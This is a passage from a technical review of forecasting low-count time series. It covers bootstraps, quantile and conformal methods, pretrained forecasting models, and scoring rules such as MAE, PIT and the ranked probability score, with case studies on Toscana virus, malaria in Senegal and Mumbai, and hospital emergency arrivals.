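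Suppose the chance of demand is 50% after a month with demand and 20% after an empty month. The chance that the next three months are all empty is then 32% if last month had demand and 51% if it had none. The empirical distribution would give the same probability in both cases. The added noise also lets WSS produce counts above the past maximum, although Damato and colleagues suspect that rounding to positive whole numbers makes its quantiles too high.

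Zhou and Viswanathan (2011) instead resample order sizes and the gaps between orders. Without added noise, no single order in their forecasts can exceed the largest past one, but the total over several months can exceed any past total. Both bootstraps assume that order sizes do not depend on the timing of orders. Altay and colleagues (2012) found correlations between the two in real demand, as might happen if customers who wait longer order more.

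### Forecasting a quantile directly

A forecaster who needs only the 95% quantile can train a model to predict that number. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the training loss is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q

(1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which demand exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by one unit reduces the loss by 0.95 if demand exceeds the original forecast and increases it by 0.05 otherwise. This lowers the expected loss as long as demand has more than a 5% chance of exceeding the forecast, so the best forecast is the 95% quantile.

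A quantile model can be a regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that the link between the predictors and the quantile will stay the same. High quantiles need a lot of data, because only about ten days in a thousand exceed the 99% quantile and those days largely determine the estimate. Quantiles estimated separately can also cross, so that the 90% forecast is lower than the 80% one. Sorting them removes the contradiction but doesn't make them more accurate.

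### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction uses the size of past errors to put an interval around any point forecast. In the split version, which *Applying Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbors to time series data* (2021) calls inductive, the forecaster fits a model to one part of the data and records its absolute errors on another part. With 39 errors, the 38th smallest becomes the half-width of a 95% interval around the next forecast. The next error is equally likely to take any of 40 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 38 in 40 (95%) chance of being no larger than the 38th. With fewer than 19 errors, the method cannot guarantee 95% coverage with a finite interval.

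The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Time series often violate this, for example when demand grows and the errors grow with it. Some methods therefore adjust the interval width as results come in. *CONTINA* (2025), a paper on traffic demand, traces this approach to Gibbs and Candès (2021), whose intervals widen after a miss and narrow after a success. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) drops exchangeability and limits how far coverage can fall short. Under further assumptions, the shortfall shrinks to zero in long series. The R package *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) provides several of these methods for forecasts more than one step ahead.

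Even with the guarantee, coverage is correct only on average. For the earlier seasonal product, with means of 2 and 20 and α = 0.2, the half-width is 15 if the point forecasts are correct and many errors have been recorded. The interval covers practically every quiet month, where it runs from 0 to 17, but only about 90% of busy months, where it runs from 5 to 35. Overall coverage is 95%. Dividing each error by an estimated standard deviation would fix this, but the forecaster would need a formula for how the variance depends on the mean, which is much of what choosing between a Poisson and a negative binomial involves.

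Damato and colleagues tested conformal quantiles around a smoothing forecast, with negative values set to zero. On the 18-month series, the loss at the 99% quantile was 7.51, worse even than that of the empirical distribution. The researchers attribute this to conformal methods being unsuitable for counts. Short histories probably contributed, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the conformal quantiles also did worse than the empirical distribution at the 99% level on Walmart sales, which had more than five years of daily data. They did better at the 80% and 90% levels on those sales. The test covered only one point forecast and one conformal procedure, so it is stronger evidence against using a standard conformal option for extreme quantiles than against conformal methods in general.

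### Pretrained models

Since 2024, companies and universities have released neural networks trained on large collections of time series, which can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. In one set of benchmark results that *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reviews, three such models had a lower average quantile loss than every statistical model listed. Most series in that benchmark, GIFT-Eval, do not have many zeros. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) found that only 24% of its forecast windows were at least 40% zeros. In another benchmark, BOOM, the share was 1.6%.

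Most of these models do not use a count distribution. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and uses the median as its point forecast. A retailer who wants to stock to the 95% or 99% quantile therefore has to extrapolate. Moirai-1.1, from 2024, is an exception because it outputs a mixture of several distributions, including a negative binomial, but its successor, Moirai-2.0, outputs quantiles. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* that count distributions are rare among transformer forecasters generally. Their own network, trained to forecast deaths in armed conflicts, has a zero-inflated negative binomial output.

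Ebrahim and colleagues tested five pretrained models on the simulated product, with histories of 24 to 200 periods. TimesFM-3's scaled loss, averaged over the nine deciles, ranged from 0.288 to 0.325 depending on the length of the history, and the other four models scored similarly. The empirical deciles scored 0.282 to 0.314 and beat TimesFM-3 at every length, while an automatic Gaussian ARIMA model scored 0.341 to 0.380. The pretrained models had apparently learned to treat such a series much like independent draws, which was the right approach here. But in 32% to 46% of the periods forecast, some TimesFM-3 quantiles crossed and had to be sorted.

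The point forecasts were less useful. A product that sells on 30% of days has median daily sales of zero, so a shop that stocked to the TimesFM-3 median would run out persistently. Using the average of the model's nine deciles instead removed nearly all of this downward bias.

Schoess and von Wangenheim found a related problem in real data when they tested whether 12 pretrained models could rank the next 64 days or hours by the chance of any activity, using retail sales, online purchases, taxi pickups and web traffic. Seven of the models report a median, which is zero whenever the chance of activity is below 50%, so a day with a 1% chance looks the same as one with a 49% chance. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, no model beat a simple seasonal or trend-like ranking by more than 0.031. Much of the missing information was inside the networks. A simple linear model trained on the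 internal values of six of them improved the ranking in 29 of 30 cases.

Their test measured the timing of demand, not its size. Damato and colleagues compared models on 40,000 real series but left out pretrained ones. It is therefore still largely unknown how well pretrained models forecast the 95% or 99% quantile of low real counts.

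## How count forecasts are scored

The best model can depend on the score, so forecasters need to know what a score measures before they use it to choose a model. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on 30,490 series of daily sales from the M5 competition. The negative binomial had the lower average loss at the 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles, but the Poisson had the lower average loss at the 75% and 83.5% quantiles.

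### Squared error and absolute error

Let Y be the next count, μ its mean and m the point forecast. The expected squared error is the variance of Y plus (μ − m)², so it is smallest when the forecast is the mean. The case for Gaussian models relied on this result, which follows from writing the error as (Y − μ) + (μ − m) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(μ − m)(Y − μ), averages zero because Y − μ does.

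The median minimizes the expected absolute error. The argument is the same as the earlier one for the 95% quantile, but with equal penalties on both sides. Raising a whole-number forecast from m to m + 1 lowers the error by 1 if the count is above m and raises it by 1 otherwise, so it lowers the expected error as long as P(Y ≤ m) is below one half. The median is the smallest m where that probability reaches one half, so raising the forecast further doesn't help. The expected error is linear between whole numbers, so no fractional forecast can do better.

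For a Poisson distribution with mean 2, the expected absolute error is 2 for a forecast of 0, 1.27 for 1, 1.08 for 2 and 1.44 for 3. The mean and median are both 2, so the choice of score makes no difference. The choice matters much more for products that seldom sell.

### When zero is the best forecast

Kolassa uses Poisson series with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 to show the problem. In all three, the probability of zero is above one half, so the median is zero.

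| Mean | Probability of zero | Absolute error, forecasting 0 | Absolute error, forecasting the mean | Squared error, forecasting 0 | Squared error, forecasting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

If a product sells an average of 0.3 units a day, always forecasting zero gives a lower expected absolute error than forecasting the true mean. Across 1,000 such products, the zero forecasts add up to zero, but the shop sells about 300 units a day.

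The errors for the mean forecast come from a formula in *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* (2026) that reduces to 2μe^(−μ) when μ is below 1. The study uses the formula as a reference for bike forecasts and warns that it is not a lower limit on absolute error. Forecasting zero gives a smaller absolute error, as the table shows.

The median also moves in jumps. Tichy and colleagues point out that the median of a Poisson distribution jumps from 0 to 1 when the mean passes 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A tiny change in expected sales can therefore change the forecast by a whole unit. For a negative binomial, the same jump happens at a mean of (2^α − 1)/α. This is 1 when α = 1 and 6.2 when α = 5, so a product with very irregular demand could sell six units a day on average and still have a median of zero.

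Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, calls three common measures "inherently unsuitable for count data": the mean absolute error (MAE), the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and the weighted mean absolute percentage error (weighted MAPE). The MASE divides the MAE by the average absolute change between neighbouring periods in the past data, and the weighted MAPE divides it by average sales. Neither divisor depends on the forecast, so the best forecast for each series under all three measures is the median. For Poisson sales with a mean of 0.3, the median is zero. An all-zero forecast always has a weighted MAPE of 100%, while forecasting the true mean in this example gives 148%.

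Kolassa recommends squared error for point forecasts. Anyone who has to report one of the other three measures should also report the bias, which would expose the all-zero forecast.

The ordinary MAPE, which divides each error by the actual count, is undefined when the count is zero. Even with the zeros left out, it favours low forecasts, because a miss of one unit counts as 100% when sales are 1 but only 25% when they are 4. For a Poisson with mean 2, the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error over the non-zero periods is 1, half the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) summarises three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors.

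### The case for absolute error

Absolute error suits a forecaster who wants the median. Tichy and colleagues interpret the mean absolute error (MAE) as the average surplus or shortage for a planner who orders the median. The median is also the cheapest order if a surplus unit costs as much as a missing one. These costs are unequal for many slow-moving goods, because a surplus unit can sell next week while a disappointed customer may go elsewhere.

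Gneiting attributes misleading comparisons of point forecasts to a mismatch between forecasts and scores rather than to any one score. In a simulation of a volatile asset price that averages 1, one forecaster knew how the price was generated and reported its true mean each day, while another always forecast 0.05. The second forecaster had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). When the informed forecaster reported the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a point forecast should either announce the score in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile.

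This answers much of Kolassa's objection, but not the practical part. A retailer who asks for medians and scores them correctly will still receive a long list of zeros, which are almost no help in deciding how much to stock.

### Coverage on whole numbers

The 95% interval for the van drivers had a probability of 97.0%, and the excess can be larger at lower means. For a Poisson with mean 2, cutting off equal probabilities at both ends gives these intervals:

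| Nominal coverage | Interval | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 3 | 72.2% |
| 80% | 0 to 4 | 94.7% |
| 90% | 0 to 5 | 98.3% |
| 95% | 0 to 5 | 98.3% |

The 90% and 95% intervals both run from 0 to 5. Zero alone has a probability of 13.5%, so the lower end cannot cut off just 2.5%, or even 10%. At the upper end, stopping at 4 covers slightly too little probability, so the intervals must include 5, which raises their coverage to 98.3%. A forecaster with a perfect model should therefore expect 98.3% coverage from the 95% interval, and coverage of exactly 95% would suggest a problem.

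The model whose coverage is closest to 95% can therefore be the wrong one. Suppose the counts are negative binomial with mean 2 and α = 0.2. The correct 95% interval, 0 to 6, contains 98.4% of outcomes. The Poisson interval, 0 to 5, contains 96.2% and looks better, although the Poisson variance is too small.

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe a calibration condition that allows for whole-number outcomes. If forecast probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, at most 97.5% of outcomes should fall below the 97.5% quantile, and at least 97.5% should fall at or below it. When the Poisson model is correct, the shares are 94.7% and 98.3%, so it passes. The Poisson model fails when the counts are negative binomial, because only 96.2% are at or below its quantile of 5. A shortfall that small would take about 600 observations to reach twice its standard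 error.

Another remedy is to count an outcome at the edge of the interval as partly covered. *Spatial aggregation with respect to a population distribution* uses such "fuzzy" intervals to measure coverage more precisely. In the Poisson example, counting each outcome of 5 as 7% covered would bring the expected coverage down to exactly 95%.

The interval score for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, with no target for coverage. Lower scores are better. If counts are Poisson with mean 2, the expected score is 7.0 for the interval 0 to 4, 5.9 for 0 to 5 and 6.2 for 0 to 6. The interval 0 to 5 scores best, although the coverage of 0 to 4 is much closer to 95%.

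### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) tests the whole predictive distribution, whereas coverage tests one interval at a time. For each outcome y, the forecaster calculates F(y), the forecast probability of a value of y or lower. If a continuous forecast is correct, 10% of outcomes fall below its 10% quantile, another 10% between its 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of F(y) is flat apart from chance variation.

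With counts, the histogram of F(y) is uneven even if the forecast is perfect. Under a Poisson with mean 2, F(y) can only be 0.135, 0.406, 0.677, 0.857, 0.947 or a value above 0.98. In a histogram with ten bars, five would be empty and two would each hold 27% of the outcomes.

The randomised PIT replaces F(y) with a random number between F(y − 1) and F(y):

U = F(y − 1) + V × (F(y) − F(y − 1))

V is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each outcome. In the Poisson example, an outcome of 3 gives a value of U between 0.677 and 0.857. The width of that range, 0.180, is the probability of an outcome of 3. Every other count also has a range as wide as its probability, so the values of U are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecast is correct.

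Each outcome gives one value of U, and these values can be used directly in a standard statistical test, as in Kolassa's comparison of retail forecasts. *A Bayesian mixture model for Poisson network autoregression* notes that the values are also independent when the one-step forecasts are correct. A run of high values therefore suggests that the mean equation leaves something out. The drawback is that two analysts with the same data and forecasts will get slightly different histograms.

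In 2009, Czado, Gneiting and Held removed the randomness by spreading each outcome evenly over its range. In the same example, an outcome of 3 adds 13% of an observation to the bar from 0.6 to 0.7, 55% to the next bar and 32% to the one after that. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) shows that this gives the same result as averaging the randomised version over infinitely many repetitions. Removing the randomness makes tests based on the transform more likely to detect a wrong model.

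Both versions produce a U-shaped histogram when predictive distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in the tails. Suppose the forecasts are Poisson with mean 20 and the counts are negative binomial with the same mean and α = 0.2, as in the busy months of the earlier seasonal product. The lowest of ten bars holds 32% of outcomes and the highest holds 25%, instead of 10% each. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes an upside-down U for forecasts that are too wide. Tall bars only on the left mean the forecasts were too high, and tall bars only on the right mean they were too low.

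A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for a good forecast, as Liboschik and colleagues point out. A forecaster could ignore the season, issue the long-run distribution of a seasonal series every month, and still get a flat histogram over many years. Errors from intervals that are too wide in winter and too narrow in summer can also partly cancel out in the histogram. Separate histograms for high and low forecasts would expose some of these errors.

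In 2024, Yang introduced a check called the double PIT, which keeps the uneven values of F(y) and compares them with the uneven pattern that the forecasts imply. Resin and colleagues show that a forecast can pass this check and fail the randomised PIT, or the reverse, so neither can replace the other.

### Scores for a whole distribution

A single score can measure both calibration and sharpness, and it should give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution does as well. Squared error is proper, but it isn't strictly proper because a Poisson and a negative binomial with the same mean get the same score.

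The logarithmic score, −log P(Y = y), uses only the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count y. The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities at every whole number k:

Ranked probability score = Σₖ (F(k) − 1{y ≤ k})²

The term 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the observed count is k or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both scores.

If the observed count is 1, a Poisson forecast with mean 2 gives it a probability of 0.271, for a logarithmic score of 1.31. A negative binomial forecast with mean 2 and variance 4 gives it a probability of 0.25, for a score of 1.39. The Poisson forecast therefore has the better score for this observation, since lower is better.

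The ranked probability score reverses the result. The Poisson's cumulative probabilities are 0.135 at zero, 0.406 at one and 0.677 at two, so its score is

0.135² + (1 − 0.406)² + (1 − 0.677)² + … = 0.50

For the negative binomial, the cumulative probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6875, and the score is

0.25² + (1 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.6875)² + … = 0.46

The table adds two other possible observations.

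| Observed count | Logarithmic, Poisson | Logarithmic, negative binomial | Ranked probability, Poisson | Ranked probability, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.67 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 4.42 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 3.12 |

One observation is not enough to tell which model is better. If the counts are negative binomial, the negative binomial model does better on average under both scores, by 0.135 on the logarithmic score and 0.031 on the ranked probability score. But counts of seven or more, which occur in 3.5% of periods, account for 0.093 of the 0.135 difference in logarithmic score. A short test period could easily contain no counts that high.

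The logarithmic score's sensitivity to rare events can be a drawback. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (Choi, Spencer and Dey, 2026) gives an example in which 80% of the data come from a narrow distribution around zero and 20% from a much wider one. The score can favour a heavy-tailed model centred on 3 over a model that fits the main group well. The paper proposes scores that limit the effect of any one improbable observation. For a hospital or a spare-parts store, though, the rare high counts may be the main reason to forecast, and a score that gives them less weight could favour the wrong model.

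The ranked probability score takes into account how far the forecast probabilities lie from the observed count. Suppose two forecasts both give the observed count, 5, a probability of 10%. One divides the other 90% equally between 4 and 6, while the other puts it all on 0. Their logarithmic scores are identical, but their ranked probability scores are 0.405 and 4.05. For this reason, *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models* uses the continuous version of the score for West Nile virus forecasts.

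If a forecast gives the observed count zero probability, the logarithmic score is infinite, but the ranked probability score stays finite. Empirical distributions give zero probability to any count outside the range of the past data. A Gaussian model produces a density rather than a probability, so its logarithmic score is not directly comparable with that of a count model. Rounding the Gaussian distribution to whole numbers before scoring makes the two comparable.

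Neither score applies to a quasi-Poisson forecast, which has no probabilities. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, one of several in the tscount package, needs only a mean and a variance:

Dawid-Sebastiani score = (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ

### Quantile scores and averages over many series

The quantile score is the loss defined earlier for training quantile models, though some researchers multiply it by two. The ranked probability score is twice the average of this loss, before any doubling, over all quantile levels from 0 to 1, so it covers both the middle of the distribution and the tails. A planner who cares mostly about high counts can look at the upper quantiles separately. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) reports the loss at the 95% quantile and an average over several high quantiles because authorities have to prepare for high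 numbers of applicants. It also reports the logarithmic and ranked probability scores.

The true distribution has the lowest expected loss at every quantile. On the M5 sales, neither the Poisson nor the negative binomial forecasts had the lowest loss at every quantile, which suggests that neither was exactly right.

The way losses are combined across thousands of series can also change which model ranks first. Corani and colleagues simulated data from a standard Gaussian distribution and compared the true model with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small. At the 99% quantile, the wrong model had the lower loss in 91% of series with four test periods and 58% of series with 28. Most short tests contain no outcome above the 99% quantile, and in those tests the lower forecast always has the lower loss. The true model does better in the few tests that do contain one, by enough to give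 it the lower average loss. It had the lower loss in most series only when they had 100 test periods.

The same thing seems to have happened with real sales. At the 99.5% quantile on the M5 data, the Poisson had the better average rank even with all 28 test days, while the negative binomial had the lower average loss. Corani and colleagues divided each series' loss by a measure of the series' scale before averaging, so that fast-selling products would not dominate. The negative binomial had the lower average loss with all three measures they tried. They recommend average scaled loss over average rank, and the simulation supports this recommendation because the right answer was known there.

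## Does the distribution change the point forecast?

Expected squared error is smallest when the forecast is the mean, so changing the distribution can lower it only by improving the estimate of the mean. Many comparisons of count and Gaussian models change the mean equation along with the distribution, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the error.

### Toscana virus in Italy

Sandflies spread Toscana virus, which can cause meningitis and encephalitis. Santangelo, Pizzamiglio and Vella (2026), in *Seasonal Dynamics and Forecasting of Toscana Virus Infections in Italy, 2016–2027*, modelled monthly counts of confirmed infections acquired in Italy from January 2016 to December 2025. The counts peaked every summer and were often zero in winter. They fitted three models to the data up to 2023 and tested them on 2024 and 2025.

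| Error on the test years | SARIMA | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 4.75 | 4.99 | 5.39 |
| Root mean squared error | 7.63 | 11.59 | 13.57 |

The data were overdispersed around the fitted means, with an estimated α of 0.143 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.092 to 0.294. Even so, the negative binomial model had the largest errors. Santangelo and colleagues recommend SARIMA for short-term forecasts of the virus but warn against extending the result to other diseases.

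They chose the SARIMA version by its error on the same two test years, which gave it a small unfair advantage. The four versions they tried had root mean squared errors between 7.63 and 7.79, and even the worst beat both count models on both measures. The version with the best AIC on the training data had an error of 7.74.

A more serious problem is that the models had different mean equations. The SARIMA forecast starts from the long-run mean and adds 64% of the amount by which the same month last year differed from it. It then adjusts for recent errors, so that one extra case last month raises the forecast by about 0.65 cases in any season. The two count models instead used this equation:

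log μₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ sin(2πt/12) + β₃ cos(2πt/12) + β₄yₜ₋₁

The last term puts the previous month's raw count inside an exponential. With the Poisson estimate of 0.022 for β₄, a rise in the previous month's count from 10 to 60 triples the forecast. If the equation used log(yₜ₋₁ + 1) with a weight of 0.3, the same rise would raise the forecast by 67%.

The count models also had a trend, which raised the Poisson mean by about 9% a year, while SARIMA had none. Infections had grown unevenly. Fotakis, Di Maggio and colleagues (2025) found in *Human neuroinvasive Toscana virus infections in Italy from 2016 to 2023* that incidence in 2022 and 2023 was nearly 2.6 times that of the previous six years. Italy had 238 locally acquired cases in 2024 and 115 in 2025, according to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The trend fitted to the training years kept rising through 2025, even though cases fell by about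 half that year.

### One bad August

The Poisson model's mean absolute error was only 5% higher than SARIMA's, but its root mean squared error was 52% higher. This suggests that most of its extra error came from a few large misses.

One of those misses was probably August 2025. The published SARIMA forecasts for 2026 and 2027 make it possible to work back to some of the 2025 counts, because from the spring onwards each month's forecast is a constant plus a fixed share of the value a year earlier. The calculation gives 41 cases in July 2025 and 30 in August. The Poisson equation for August then has four parts, for the constant, the trend, the season and the July count:

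log μ = −0.85 + 0.81 + 3.35 + 0.90 = 4.21

This is a forecast of about 67 cases, more than twice the actual number. The July count alone multiplies the forecast by 2.5. The negative binomial equation gives about 75.

These figures assume that the test forecasts used the actual July count, and they depend on rounded coefficients. Allowing for the rounding, August 2025 accounts for between a third and three fifths of each count model's total squared error over the two years. Without that month, the Poisson model's mean absolute error would be about 3.6. SARIMA's would be higher over the same 23 months, unless it also missed August 2025 by more than about 30 cases.

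The count equations may well have forecast quiet months better. For February 2026, the published SARIMA forecast is 2.1 cases, while the Poisson equation gives about 0.04 after a January without cases. The lower forecast is more realistic for a virus spread by sandflies.

The forecast table has other weaknesses that the accuracy measures could not detect. SARIMA's forecast for July falls from 32.0 cases in 2026 to 25.4 in 2027, while its forecast for December rises from 1.8 to 3.2. The seasonal pattern fades because the model pulls every month's forecast towards the long-run mean, although Santangelo and colleagues describe the seasonality as stable. The 95% intervals extend about 13.5 cases above the forecast in both April and July 2026, even though the forecasts are 1.7 and 32.0 cases. The study did not use coverage to choose a model, so it provides no evidence that these intervals are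 reliable.

Santangelo and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single split of the data, had no weather or other environmental predictors and did not try every specification. Their SARIMA model had smaller errors than their two regressions in 2024 and 2025. To test the distributions, they would have had to fit the same mean equation with each one.

### How the distribution affects the estimated mean

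The Poisson and negative binomial regressions shared a mean equation, but their forecasts differed because the two fits weight the same errors differently.

In a log-linear regression with predictors xₜ, the Poisson coefficients solve Σₜ (yₜ − μₜ)xₜ = 0, as described earlier. For a given α, the negative binomial coefficients solve

Σₜ (yₜ − μₜ)xₜ / (1 + αμₜ) = 0

The negative binomial therefore multiplies each error by 1/(1 + αμₜ). With α = 0.143, the weight is 0.87 in a month with an expected count of 1 and 0.19 in a month with an expected count of 30, so a miss of ten cases at the summer peak has less than a quarter of the influence of the same miss in a quiet month. Least squares with an exponential mean instead multiplies each error by μₜ, which gives errors in the peak month 30 times the weight of errors in the quiet month.

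In a long series with the right mean equation, the weights have little effect on the coefficients. If the equation is wrong, no set of coefficients fits every month, and the weights determine which months fit best.

Suppose a disease normally has 2 expected cases in a quiet month and 30 in a peak month. In wet years the quiet months rise to 4 and the peak months to 36, but the model allows only one percentage effect for wet years. With plenty of data and equal numbers of quiet and peak months, the three fits give these results:

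| Fit | Estimated wet-year effect | Quiet month (true mean 4) | Peak month (true mean 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | +20% | 2.4 | 36.1 |
| Poisson | +25% | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| Negative binomial, α = 0.143 | +40% | 2.8 | 42.0 |

The negative binomial forecast is the closest in quiet months but overshoots the peak by six cases. Squared error depends mostly on the peaks, so by that measure the negative binomial looks much worse than the other two. It would do better on percentage error, because its forecast for quiet months is 30% too low, compared with 38% for the Poisson and 40% for least squares.

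Something similar probably happened with Toscana virus. The negative binomial fit had a larger seasonal wave, with a height of 3.8 on the log scale compared with 3.4 for the Poisson, and a slightly steeper trend. The larger wave and steeper trend both raised its forecast for August 2025, which was already far too high. The negative binomial's poor result is therefore a sign of a problem in the mean equation, not evidence that the counts were Poisson.

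### Malaria in Senegal

Diao, Absil and Diallo (2023), in *Generalized Linear Models to Forecast Malaria Incidence*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They forecast monthly malaria cases one month ahead in three regions of Senegal, using the previous month's cases, rainfall, temperature and humidity. They fitted the models to about 80 months of data and tested them on the 24 months of 2015 and 2016. The models combined Gaussian, Poisson and negative binomial distributions with different link functions, which determine how the predictors' effects combine. The effects add up under an identity link and multiply under a log link, and a square-root link lies in between.

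The table gives the root mean squared errors on the test data for Dakar, where monthly cases can run into the thousands.

| Link | Gaussian | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2,384 | 2,690 | 3,556 |
| Square root | not fitted | 2,303 | 3,235 |
| Log | 2,353 | 2,297 | 2,424 |

The effect of the distribution on the point forecast depends on the mean equation, as expected from the weighting argument. With a log link, the three distributions' errors are within 6% of one another, but with an identity link, the negative binomial's error is 49% above the Gaussian's. Under an identity link, each fit divides the errors by the variance it assumes. At an α of about 0.11, a month with 500 expected cases has almost 100 times the weight of a month with 5,000 in the negative binomial fit, 10 times in the Poisson fit and the same weight in the Gaussian fit.

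The errors on the training data follow the same order. With a log link, they are 2,466 for the Gaussian, 2,523 for the Poisson and 3,737 for the negative binomial. The Gaussian must have the lowest training error for any given link, because least squares minimises that error. The order can differ on new data. In Fatick, a more rural region, the negative binomial with an identity link had the highest training error of the three distributions but the lowest test error, 527 compared with 544 for the Poisson and 579 for the Gaussian.

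Changing the predictors affected forecast error at least as much as changing the distribution. When Diao and colleagues removed the weather variables from the Poisson model with an identity link, leaving only last month's cases, the test error fell from 2,690 to 2,368 in Dakar and from 544 to 408 in Fatick. The training error rose in both regions, so the weather variables had improved the fit to the training data but made the forecasts for the two test years worse.

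Diao and colleagues recommend the Poisson with an identity link, based on several accuracy measures and on a Vuong test, which compares the likelihoods of two models. The test usually favoured the Poisson over the negative binomial. This result is hard to reconcile with the size of the forecast errors. A Poisson count with a mean of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, while the forecasts for Dakar missed by more than 2,000. The Poisson may estimate the mean reasonably well here, but it cannot describe the spread.

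### Malaria in Mumbai

In a second malaria study, *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence*, Somaraj, Chougale and colleagues (2026) made the opposite recommendation. They analysed monthly cases in the Mumbai region from 2012 to 2019, first fitting ordinary Poisson and negative binomial regressions with the same trend, monthly effects and weather variables. The negative binomial had a far better AIC (1,412 compared with 13,253 for the Poisson), but the Poisson had the lower root mean squared error on the data used for fitting (368 compared with 399).

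The study reports an α of 6.80. This must be the size parameter, which is the reciprocal of α in the variance μ + αμ², because using 6.80 in that formula would imply typical deviations of about 260% from the mean. The reciprocal, about 0.15, implies a typical deviation of 38%, in line with the average percentage error of 34%.

They then added dependence on past errors with a GLARMA (generalized linear autoregressive moving average) model and compared this model with two Gaussian regressions with autoregressive errors. They refitted each model as the forecasting date moved forward. The table shows average absolute percentage errors.

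| Model | 3 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, raw counts | 49% | 77% |
| Gaussian, log counts | 37% | 53% |
| GLARMA, Poisson | 33% | 38% |
| GLARMA, negative binomial | 31% | 36% |

All four models had the same predictors and two autoregressive terms, but the effects in the mean equation add up in the first model and multiply in the other three. That difference alone separates the two Gaussian models by 12 percentage points at three months and 24 at twelve.

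The gap between the log model and GLARMA is harder to interpret, because their point forecasts were calculated differently. Somaraj and colleagues corrected the log model's forecast upwards to the mean, but for GLARMA they took the median of the simulated conditional means, so that a few runaway simulations would not inflate the forecast. Percentage errors favour low forecasts, so this choice probably helped GLARMA. All the models also used the actual weather in the forecast months, which a health office would not have known in advance.

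The negative binomial's small lead over the Poisson may come from its weights, which suit a percentage error better, although in the ordinary regressions the Poisson did slightly better even on percentage error. Or the lead may come from how GLARMA uses past errors. It divides each one by the model's standard deviation before using it in the next forecast. At an expected count of 1,000, that standard deviation is 32 for the Poisson and about 385 for the negative binomial. For the same percentage miss, the scaled error grows with the square root of the mean under the Poisson but levels off under the negative binomial. The distribution is therefore part of the mean equation, and the two forecasts would differ even if the coefficients were estimated perfectly.

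### Emergency arrivals in Santiago de Compostela

Reboredo and colleagues fitted INGARCH models to hospital arrivals. These models allow a cleaner comparison because they all use the same recursion for the mean and the same effects for Mondays, weekends, winter and the COVID-19 pandemic. They forecast arrivals one day ahead throughout 2019 and 2020.

| Distribution | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
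|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 981 | 24.58 |
| Negative binomial, variance proportional to the mean | 979 | 24.52 |
| Negative binomial, variance μ + αμ² | 1,021 | 25.16 |

The largest difference in mean absolute error is about 0.6 patients a day, at a hospital that averaged about 400. The Poisson and the proportional version are practically tied, which fits the weighting argument, because both assume a variance proportional to the mean and so weight errors similarly. The quadratic version gives less weight to busy days and has the largest error. But the weights probably do not explain the whole difference. With the estimated size parameter of 235, the weight of a day with 400 expected arrivals relative to one with 300 differs by only about 18% between the Poisson and the quadratic version. Differences in how well the software maximised each likelihood could also have contributed.

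The predictive distributions differed much more than the point forecasts. The Poisson model's probability integral transform histogram was U-shaped, so too many days fell in the tails of its predictive distributions. The proportional negative binomial's histogram was flat within the limits expected from chance. Squared error alone gave no reason to prefer the proportional negative binomial to the Poisson.

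### Gaussian forecasts of simulated counts

In *Coherent forecasting for count time series using Box-Jenkins's AR(p) model*, Maiti, Biswas and Das (2016) simulated counts from INAR models and forecast them with ordinary Gaussian autoregressions. The Gaussian models did as well as the true INAR models, especially for forecasts of the mean. They did poorly for quantiles, as *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes* notes in its review of earlier work.

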